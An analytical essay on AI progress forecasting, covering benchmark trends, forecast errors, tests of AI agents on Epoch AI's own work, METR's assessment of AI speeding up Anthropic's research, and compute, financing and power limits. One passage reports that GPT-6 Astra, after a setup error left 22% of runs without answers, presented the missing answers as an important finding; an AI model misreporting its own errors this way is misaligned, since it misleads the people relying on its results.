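A flexible curve will usually fit past data at least as well as a straight line, even if progress was perfectly steady, so a close fit is weak evidence for the curve. Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to the models released up to some date, measured the curve's error on later models, then added one more data point and repeated the test. The main score was the average error over the following six months. Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, partly because developers who release models more often can appear to progress faster. The main conclusions held in all four.

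On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, the straight line did clearly worse than the reasoning split, which gives reasoning models their own trend and did best across the three. Reasoning models started higher than other models and then improved about two to three times as fast. Several of the accelerating curves did nearly as well as the split, so we can't tell from the data whether the pace jumped once or is still rising. This matters a great deal for timelines, because curves that nearly coincide up to 2026 can reach a distant milestone years apart.

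A single straight line fit the WeirdML data best, with no sign of acceleration. Models taking this test get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and developers have not been training them for those conditions. The data also cover only about a year before reasoning models, so Epoch AI could easily have missed a change.

The winning curve benefits from hindsight, because nobody extrapolating in the spring of 2024, before the first reasoning model, would have drawn a separate line for such models. The ECI allows a rough estimate of the resulting forecast error. The AI Futures Project's August update assumed current growth of 15 points a year. If that is two to three times the old pace, the old pace was between 5 and 7.5 points a year, and extending it for two years would have given a forecast 15 to 20 points too low. For scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5,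 released about fourteen months apart, differ by 20 points.

Progress since then appears to have exceeded even the faster trend. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on the ECI in November, above the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra. One model is weak evidence of another acceleration, but METR's time horizons have also been well above the trend it published in March 2025.

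### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

AI researchers have made over-optimistic forecasts since the field began. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals are still training them. Extrapolating from past trends has also led to overestimates. Training compute soon grew far more slowly than OpenAI's 2018 trend implied.

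The more recent *AI 2027* included a 2025 scenario of fast progress in coding. In that scenario, AI could complete software tasks that take people months by late 2026, and tasks that take them more than a year by the end of 2027. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam compares this and other extrapolations with the success rates OpenAI and Google have published for AI agents on their own researchers' tasks. At an 80% success rate, the agents could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools.

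Forecasters also estimate time horizons from a model's ECI score, using the rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points. According to Naam, this rule gives task lengths 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. *AI 2027* was too high by a factor of more than 100.

Part of the gap exists because METR times people who are new to a task, whereas the researchers at OpenAI and Google know their own projects. Witkin points out that when METR tested issues from its own software, its engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than the people it paid for timings. Dividing the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps by those numbers leaves a gap of roughly two- to eightfold. Naam acknowledges this problem and notes that *AI 2027* had warned of it. The benchmarks may still overstate what models can do. Witkin calculates that almost two thirds of the task families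 he could identify in the main part of METR's original suite were public or had public solutions, so models may have seen some of the answers in training.

The gap's effect on forecast dates depends on whether it is growing. A 33-fold overestimate is about five doublings. If the length of real tasks AI can do doubled every 3.6 months, as it now does for METR's harder tasks, AI would handle real tasks of any given length about 18 months after it handled benchmark tasks of that length. For a 100-fold overestimate, the delay would be two years. But Naam argues that the length of real tasks is growing much more slowly. If so, the delay gets longer every month, and a forecast based on METR's graph could be wrong by many years. This is the more important of Naam's claims but the less certain, because it rests on a few months of data from OpenAI.

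### Testing AI on Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* proposed a more controlled comparison, choosing real tasks from a job and checking at intervals how well AI does them. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried it on his own regular work in February 2026. The AI agents failed every task, though Ho expected this to change by the end of the decade.

A larger test followed in October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and experiment planning. Each model received roughly the background a new employee would get, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

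In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), staff marked the models' results against the requirements they would set for a colleague. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of these requirements on average. Hong and colleagues warn against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, since the models may have met the easier requirements first. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing.

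Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, a difference that a forecaster would have missed by looking only at their ECI scores, which were nearly the same. Two Claude models reached the contractor standard in analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

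These tests are also limited, because they cover one small organisation and a handful of tasks, and the markers knew what they wanted. Epoch AI had also dropped basic charts from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable one on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Removing tasks as AI becomes able to do them keeps the test useful, but a headline of "no task automated" then doesn't count the tasks AI can already do.

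### How both records can be true

AI has exceeded most forecasts of its benchmark scores but fallen short of several forecasts of its usefulness. One reason is that training works best where a program can check the answer. The acceleration that Epoch AI found in programming and mathematics may therefore not extend to other work.

Recent tests of AI research skills have had similar results. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The papers' authors reviewed and rejected both attempts. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them because of results from poor or artificial data. They also left more than half of their budget for AI services unspent. The reviewers knew that an AI had written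 the submissions and may have preferred their own approach, but many of the faults were clear from the agents' records.

Inventing a new method is hard for AI agents even when they can score each attempt objectively, because they still have to think of something worth trying. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents tried to discover a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The best agent achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after using thousands of dollars' worth of chip time.

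Selective evidence makes the surprises look more one-sided than they were. The olympiad gold medal is famous, but few people remember that AI fell short of the forecast about altered pictures. The striking AI results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament come from four of its 38 resolved questions. Researchers also tend to build benchmarks from tasks that AI does badly but might soon do well, and retire them when models approach the maximum score, so scores on most benchmarks in use at any time are rising rapidly. Sceptics are selective too. For example, Naam's comparison uses the 80% success rate, which gives much shorter tasks than the 50% rate in METR's headline figure.

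Use also lags behind ability, because an employer can hand over a task only when the result is good enough to use without someone redoing it. A high average score doesn't guarantee this. If a task has 20 independent requirements and all of them must be met, an AI that meets 65% of requirements would complete the task about once in 5,500 attempts. At 82% it would succeed about 2% of the time, and at 97% just over half the time. Real requirements are not independent, but the pattern explains how scores can climb for years without changing how people work, and why change may then come quickly.

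The Remote Labor Index may be showing the start of such a change. It measures how often AI agents complete freelance projects, such as architectural drawings or animations, at least as well as the paid professionals who originally did them. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (Center for AI Safety) reports that the best agent managed 2.5% of projects when the index was launched. Claude Fable 5, helped by better supporting software, later managed 15.8%, a sixfold increase that still leaves more than four projects in five failed. Even a high score would not mean that AI could replace the freelancers. Brand and Burnham (2026) observe in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, whereas much of a real job is working out what needs doing.

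### A correctable bias or wide error

The 2021 and 2022 forecasts for benchmarks that a machine can score were biased, and forecasters can correct part of that bias. The forecasts were too low on every prominent language and mathematics test, and extending the older trends would have given forecasts that were too low again after 2024. Steinhardt's second attempt suggests that short-range forecasts improve once people take the recent pace seriously. Anyone forecasting such scores now should start from the faster trend and leave more room above it than feels natural. The correction should be modest, because most of these surprises came from a few shared causes, above all the success of large language models and then of reasoning models, and those causes may not recur.

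The correction doesn't apply to forecasts of when AI will be able to do whole jobs or transform an economy. Forecasts of practical use have often been too early, and no one can yet score a forecast of transformative AI. Shortening every timeline because AI beat expectations on the MATH benchmark would assume that AI improves at tests and at practical work together. Epoch AI's and Naam's comparisons give good reason to doubt that assumption.

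The past record mainly supports wider distributions for forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive. A wider distribution raises the chance of early arrival even if its midpoint stays the same. For example, a bell curve centred on 2045 with a standard deviation of eight years gives about an 11% chance of arrival before 2035. Raising the standard deviation to twelve years increases that chance to 20%, about the same as moving the original curve three years earlier. Widening the curve also raises the chance of arrival after 2055 by the same amount.

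The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

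## How progress can outrun the growth of compute

Epoch AI found that capability began to rise faster in 2024, even though training compute grew at a fairly steady rate from 2020 to early 2025. A forecaster who had predicted training compute perfectly would still have been surprised by this acceleration. Developers can progress faster on the same compute by finding better methods, putting compute into neglected uses, reassigning chips they already have, or letting AI do some of the research.

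### Better methods

Retraining every old design at modern scale would cost far too much, so researchers infer algorithmic progress from published results. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on standard tests of next-word prediction. They fitted a scaling law in which parameters and training tokens go further the later a model appears. In simplified form:

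L = E + A/(N × e^(at))^α + B/(D × e^(bt))^β

Here *t* is the number of years since a base year, and *a* and *b* are the yearly rates at which better methods increase the effective amounts of parameters and data. The other symbols mean what they do in the Chinchilla formula. On this measure, the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Efficiency therefore grew about 2.8 times a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3. Growth in compute still contributed more than better methods did to the improvement over those years.

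The formula assumes that a good method saves the same proportion of compute in a tiny model as in a huge one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). The 2024 estimates imply that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. When the researchers trained small models with and without the period's main innovations, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations in the literature added another factor of less than ten. They found most of the rest by training transformers and LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced in language models, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with compute, and extrapolating it to the largest models brought the total explained gain to about 6,900-fold.

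A small difference in exponents can produce this pattern. Suppose an old and a new method do equally well at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the removable error is proportional to compute to the power −0.15 under the old method and −0.18 under the new one. The old method then needs about 6 times as much compute to match a new-method run of 10²² FLOP, and about 40 times as much to match one of 10²⁶ FLOP.

So some of what forecasters call algorithmic progress depends on compute, because developers get those gains only by training larger models. If compute grew more slowly, measured algorithmic progress would probably slow too, and projections that halve the growth rate of compute but leave the rate of algorithmic progress unchanged would give dates that are too early. Later work has not lowered the headline rate, though. The 2025 benchmark study behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) estimated somewhat faster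 algorithmic progress than the 2024 paper did, but described the two estimates as broadly consistent.

Compute data can't reveal gains from better methods, because a FLOP count doesn't reflect how well the compute was used. Outsiders would need both a model's compute and its prediction error to see those gains. The perplexity series that OpenAI has begun to publish, according to thezvi, is a step in that direction.

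### Reasoning models and longer answers

A reasoning model first learns to predict text, as older models did. Its developer then gives it problems with checkable answers and uses reinforcement learning to favour reasoning that leads to correct answers. The finished model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Both the reinforcement learning and the long reasoning take compute, and earlier models used little for either.

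In *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI reported results for its first such model, o1, on the AIME, a contest for strong high-school mathematicians. GPT-4o, an older kind of model, solved 12% of the problems, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. More inference compute alone raised o1's score to 83% when it tried each problem 64 times and OpenAI took the most common answer, and to 93% when a scoring program picked from 1,000 attempts.

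Compute for reinforcement learning could grow very fast at first because it started so small. Suppose a developer spends 100 units of compute on text prediction and 1 on reinforcement learning. Multiplying the second by ten raises the total from 101 to 110, a change well within the error of any outside estimate. Another tenfold increase raises the total to 200, and a third raises it to 1,100, which takes a whole year of growth at the recent fivefold rate. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the total compute budget. *METR Time Horizons* expected a slowdown because of this limit, but still took the faster pace to suggest a median of about three years to AGI.

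Longer answers have a similar limit, since somebody has to pay for every token. The limit is much looser inside an AI company than outside. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI developing its own successors) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's guess that AI companies apply roughly 10,000 times more compute to their models than the public can. Figures for the world's inference capacity show that long answers have become affordable, but they don't show who is using them or for what.

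### Moving chips between uses

A developer can do a bigger training run without buying new chips by reassigning the ones that serve users. The half of OpenAI's compute that served users came to roughly 850,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At 40% utilisation, those chips could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. That is five times the compute used to train Grok 4, and the largest training run normally takes a year to grow by that factor.

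OpenAI has shown how quickly a company can reassign chips. On August 7, 2026, after early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, the company confined work on it to more secure research environments. Over the next week, according to OpenAI's September report on research acceleration, the chips allotted to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Allotments to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These chips moved between research projects. Taking chips from customers would cost revenue and might break contracts, so a company would need a strong reason to do it.

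A developer can move the compute that serves its users to research only once. If half its compute serves users, moving all of that half at most doubles research compute, the same as about six months of growth for a company whose compute grows fourfold a year. Chip sales, buildings and electricity contracts would look the same before and after the move.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI R&D acceleration differs from the other routes because each improvement in AI could speed up the next. The best evidence for it is METR's study of Anthropic. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked with the company's data. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, staff surveys and records of AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves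 (Brinsa 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

METR measured progress mainly with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate was that the pace of progress had doubled. That estimate covers only well-specified tasks and draws partly on evidence METR couldn't publish. METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3, and some of the team disagreed with the central estimate.

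The 95% interval understates the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers error in each model's score but not the choice of models to include. Estimates also ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, most of which fitted the data about equally well. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the drop. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case 1.4 may be the misleading figure.

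Anthropic finished training three models between July and October that the public has never used, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model had reported a speed-up of 1.7, and the newer models raised the figure to 1.9. The internal models also help show whether the pace really changed. thezvi writes that with public models alone, one could still argue that Anthropic made a single leap with Mythos and otherwise progressed at the same rate. The internal models rule that out, but an intermediate explanation is still possible. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) had a Claude model redraw METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier slope, also fit the points well.

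METR ruled out faster growth in training compute and tentatively guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI's share of the increase is about 0.7, so AI would be multiplying the pace by 1.7, the same factor that the AI Futures Project inferred. If the pace has risen only to 1.4, the lower estimate, AI would be multiplying it by about 1.3.

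Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, but he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR saw the redacted evidence and writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

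Anthropic's public account had been more cautious than its private one. The company's warning threshold is reached when AI makes overall progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Its public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and allowed that the true figure might exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed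 the threshold.

### Other explanations for the speed-up

The most interesting rival account, from *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024, is based on when each developer's progress sped up. OpenAI's models started to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. Anthropic may simply have scaled up the same kind of reinforcement learning a year later.

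One researcher METR interviewed said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, answers that a hiring spree, a trove of new data or a single breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. This is persuasive against one-off causes but much weaker against nostalgebraist's explanation, since OpenAI's faster pace lasted as well. METR's finding about compute doesn't settle the matter either, because a company can shift compute from text prediction to reinforcement learning while its total grows no faster than before. METR did see Anthropic's reinforcement-learning data and may have had good grounds for its view, but outsiders can't inspect those grounds.

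OpenAI offers a partial test, because its researchers also rely heavily on AI agents. If agents were doubling the pace of research everywhere, OpenAI should have sped up a second time. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, reports that leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the ECI, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. That is 17% faster, not twice as fast, which favours nostalgebraist's view. However, the comparison is loose because the two indexes and periods differ, and because agents at OpenAI have worked more hours than people only since June 2026, so most of their effect might not have reached finished models yet.

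### Inside OpenAI's research

OpenAI's second report on research acceleration, dated November 18, 2026, covers research work more than its results. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks, double the 23% that OpenAI estimated for March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, so their choices may explain part of the increase.

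Agents' success varied widely with the kind of work. OpenAI reports that they succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, but only 35% of those to launch one and 25% of those to write code for running and serving models. Researchers still used agents much more over time. In October, the average researcher had agents working for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per calendar day, eleven times as much as in May. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used $2,400 of agent work a day that month, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000.

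The ideas still came mostly from people. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that researchers who worked on the text-prediction stage of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Staff who worked on later training and on safety monitoring named only human ideas for both models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* points out that OpenAI's activity figures don't establish that science is moving faster.

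OpenAI asked 101 research staff how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months and, separately, how much of its compute. The median answers were 40% of headcount and 30% of compute. If 60% of a team with agents can do as much as the whole team without them, agents multiply each person's output by roughly 1.7 (1/0.6). The answers also suggest that these researchers value a given percentage of their team's compute more than the same percentage of its headcount. All of these answers are guesses about a hypothetical trade, but a multiplier of 1.7 is much lower than what Anthropic's staff report for themselves.

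In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic employees with access to the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers. Objective measures also vary widely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its staff merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, put the figure into several standard economic models. All the models implied that coding agents had at least doubled a researcher's output, provided the newer code is as good and as concise as the old, though some colleagues dispute this result.

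AI's effect on programmers' productivity is also hard to measure by experiment. METR's trial of early 2025 found that AI made experienced programmers about 20% slower. When METR tried again with newer tools, so many developers refused to work without AI that Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) judged the results unreliable in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. In METR (2026), a survey published in May, respondents said that AI had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. When asked about speed instead, their median answer was 3 times.

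### When the feedback speeds up and when it fades

Even if AI has doubled the pace of research, progress need not keep accelerating. Whether it does depends on a contest between growing research effort and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Economists describe this with a simple equation:

growth rate of A ∝ R / A^β

A is how much algorithms achieve per unit of compute, and R is research effort. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, research effort must double each time A doubles to keep A growing at the same rate. Companies have kept up so far by hiring people and buying chips.

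Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Better algorithms let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(1−β). Each doubling then takes 2^(β−1) times as long as the one before. In the table, the first doubling takes eight months.

| How fast ideas get harder to find | First four doublings, in months | Result |
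|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 8, 5.7, 4.0, 2.8 | Progress speeds up |
| β = 1 | 8, 8, 8, 8 | Progress stays steady |
| β = 1.5 | 8, 11.3, 16, 22.6 | Progress fades |

In the top row, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in about 27 months. Real methods would reach some physical limit first, but even four doublings in under two years would be a 16-fold gain from software alone. In the bottom row, progress keeps slowing even with fully automated research, unless somebody adds more chips.

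Research also requires compute for experiments. A common assumption is that effort equals the square root of the product of labour and experiment compute. If experiment compute is fixed, a hundredfold increase in labour yields only a tenfold increase in effort, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(0.5−β). Progress then accelerates only if β is below 0.5, and the case in the top row of the table changes from explosive to steady growth. AI systems doing research make the shortage worse by using chips that could otherwise run experiments.

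*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) uses this framework to separate two conclusions that people tend to merge. The first is that AI will soon fully automate AI research, and Davidson considers METR's findings strong evidence for it. The second is that progress will then keep accelerating with compute held fixed. This requires that higher ECI scores produce more AI labour, that the labour produce more total research effort, and that the effort raise the scores again. Davidson considers the findings moderate evidence for this conclusion.

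### Cotra's extrapolation and the compute bottleneck

Ajeya Cotra, who built the biological anchors model and now works at METR, has made the boldest use of the study. She took no part in it and saw only the public version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that doubling the overall pace takes far more than doubling researchers' speed.

The growth rates used earlier show why. If compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold. If benchmark scores rise with the logarithm of effective compute, doubling the pace at which they rise requires effective compute to grow 225-fold a year (15 × 15). Compute still supplies only a factor of five, so methods have to supply a factor of 45, which is about 3 to the power 3.5. Methods must therefore advance about 3.5 times as fast as before. Under Cotra's own assumptions,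 they must advance two to three times as fast.

Because effort depends on the square root of labour, she squares this to get a labour speed-up of four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining it takes more help each month. She therefore settles on a labour speed-up of roughly tenfold, which she describes as every researcher living through ten days for each day outside. She writes that if AI keeps improving and that factor keeps rising, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

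Cotra notes that the tenfold estimate is close to the 12 reported by staff, but the agreement is less impressive than it looks, since the 12 comes from emoji votes and the tenfold figure from squaring an uncertain estimate. If the overall speed-up is 1.4, as METR found with all developers included, the same arithmetic multiplies the pace of algorithmic progress by two and labour by only four. A few months ago, when Anthropic reported a fourfold gain from Mythos, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called even that very unlikely, if it meant that AI help was worth as much as every employee doing everything four times as fast.

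O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, rejects the extrapolation itself. A team with AI can write code and fix bugs in hours instead of days, but it still has to wait for cluster time to find out whether an idea works, so compute becomes the bottleneck. One of METR's interviewees described how this might begin, saying that researchers used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and now they try far more of them. OpenAI also says compute is a limiting factor that may matter more as other obstacles shrink.

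Cotra uses a square root to account for experiments. She and O'Shei disagree about how far labour can substitute for compute. The square root lets labour do so without limit, as if a brilliant enough team could learn almost anything from a handful of runs. O'Shei treats experiments more like a fixed wait. Suppose running experiments takes 40% of the time needed to find an improvement, and cleverness can't shorten that part. The table compares how much faster algorithms would then advance.

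| Labour speeds up | Pace under the square-root rule | Pace with a fixed 40% wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| 10× | 3.2× | 2.2× |
| 100× | 10× | 2.5× |
| 1,000× | 32× | 2.5× |

The assumptions give practically the same answer at a twofold labour speed-up, so years of data from slower periods can't show which is right. Their answers diverge at about the speed-up Cotra thinks Anthropic has reached.

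The truth probably lies between the columns. A better researcher chooses better experiments, runs them on smaller models and loses fewer to bugs, so the wait isn't fixed. Companies also keep buying chips. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in compute, data or ideas over the next twelve months, though its view changed several times during the study and it has little confidence in the result. But the work of Gundlach and colleagues suggests that small experiments are less useful than Cotra's argument requires. If the most valuable methods show their advantage only at large scale, researchers will have to test them in large runs that use much more compute.

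A good measurement of algorithmic progress would narrow the dispute. If algorithms at Anthropic are advancing 3.5 times as fast as before, the unavoidable wait was at most about 29% of the old research time. METR has estimated how fast they are advancing, but Anthropic redacted the estimates.

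## What could slow the growth of compute, and by how much dates would move

Slower growth in compute would hold back training runs and probably also the methods used in them. How much this would delay AI depends on when the slowdown comes and how well researchers make up for the missing chips.

### Money

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle lead the construction of AI data centres. Since early 2023 their combined capital spending has grown about 70% a year, while the cash from their businesses has grown about 23% a year. Epoch AI extended both trends and found that spending would exceed this cash around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle's spending already exceeded its cash, and Microsoft's would not do so until 2028. At Amazon, the cash left after capital spending fell to $1.2 billion in the twelve months to March 2026, from about $26 billion a year earlier, according to The Next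 Web (2026).

A profitable company can keep building after it crosses the line by borrowing, selling shares or using its savings. But further growth then depends on lenders and shareholders, and Anthropic has already tested how willing they are. In November 2025, when its revenue was running below $9 billion a year, it announced a $50 billion investment in infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt that investors have since committed to the project. The largest part, $34.5 billion, pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips, which Anthropic will lease for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stops paying. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without that promise, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt.

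Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit, and notes that investors agreed to much of the lending before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026. Suppliers' guarantees of their customers' debts are the weak point. If AI revenue stalled, suppliers would have to cover those debts just as customers ordered fewer chips, and would struggle to guarantee the next round of loans.

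Forecasts of capital spending already include a slowdown. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows spending rising from $416 billion in 2025 to $777 billion in 2026 and about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then staying almost flat until 2030. If spending flattened like this, the amount of compute bought each year would grow only as fast as chips improve per dollar, by a factor of about 1.5 a year instead of 2.5. Such forecasts change quickly, though. According to The Next Web, Wall Street's estimate of AI capital spending in 2026 rose by half between January and July of that year.

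### Chips, electricity and the 2024 forecast

In 2024 Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated how large a training run physical limits would allow by the end of the decade. If training compute kept growing fourfold a year, the largest run would reach about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI considered each possible obstacle separately:

| Limit | Supply expected by 2030 | Largest run possible |
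|---|---|---|
| Electricity at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Electricity across linked sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Chips available for training | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Training data, including images and video | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP |
| Delays as chips wait for one another's results | Not a matter of supply | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP |

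Epoch AI judged that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible and that electricity would run short first, followed by chips. The electricity estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, whose cluster needed about 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. But by 2030, chips should do four times as much work per watt, 8-bit arithmetic should double that, and runs should last three times as long. These changes cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 gigawatts.

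The study's estimates for electricity and chips now look cautious. It projected that American AI data centres would have about 30 gigawatts by 2030, but Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that they will need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. The study estimated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would require a world supply of about 100 million H100-equivalents, assuming one developer could get a fifth of them. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, and if the total keeps growing 2.6 times a year, it will pass 100 million in the autumn of 2027. Colossus 2 could already perform about 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP in eight and a half months at 40% utilisation, which is within the range the study gave for a single campus in 2030.

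Developers haven't clearly used this supply for larger runs. Grok 4 was ahead of the study's trend in July 2025, but no larger run is publicly known. For the largest run to grow from Grok 4's size to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030, it would have to grow by a factor of about 4.5 each year from now on. The study examined what was physically possible, not whether developers will put that much compute into one model.

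In November 2026 Epoch AI noted that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply, and by May the hourly price of renting one had risen about 30% that year. In 2024 the bottlenecks in chip production were high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor.

Even developers with enough money have to wait for electricity. According to the 2024 study, new transmission lines in the United States take about ten years, and new power plants wait an average of five years for a grid connection. A gas or solar plant takes less than two years to build, so a developer can get power sooner by generating its own. By 2030 this would add about 40% to the cost of the chips. Electricity is a much tighter limit in other countries, since 30 gigawatts is about 5% of average American generation but about 90% of Britain's.

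### Construction and lead times

A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build on average. Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and company statements to measure the time from the first visible clearing of land until the site's power capacity reaches one gigawatt. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports a range of 1 to 3.6 years, though the shortest time was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2. A typical gigawatt site due at the end of 2028 should therefore be under construction now. If investors lost confidence tomorrow, the supply of new sites would shrink much more in 2029 than in 2027.

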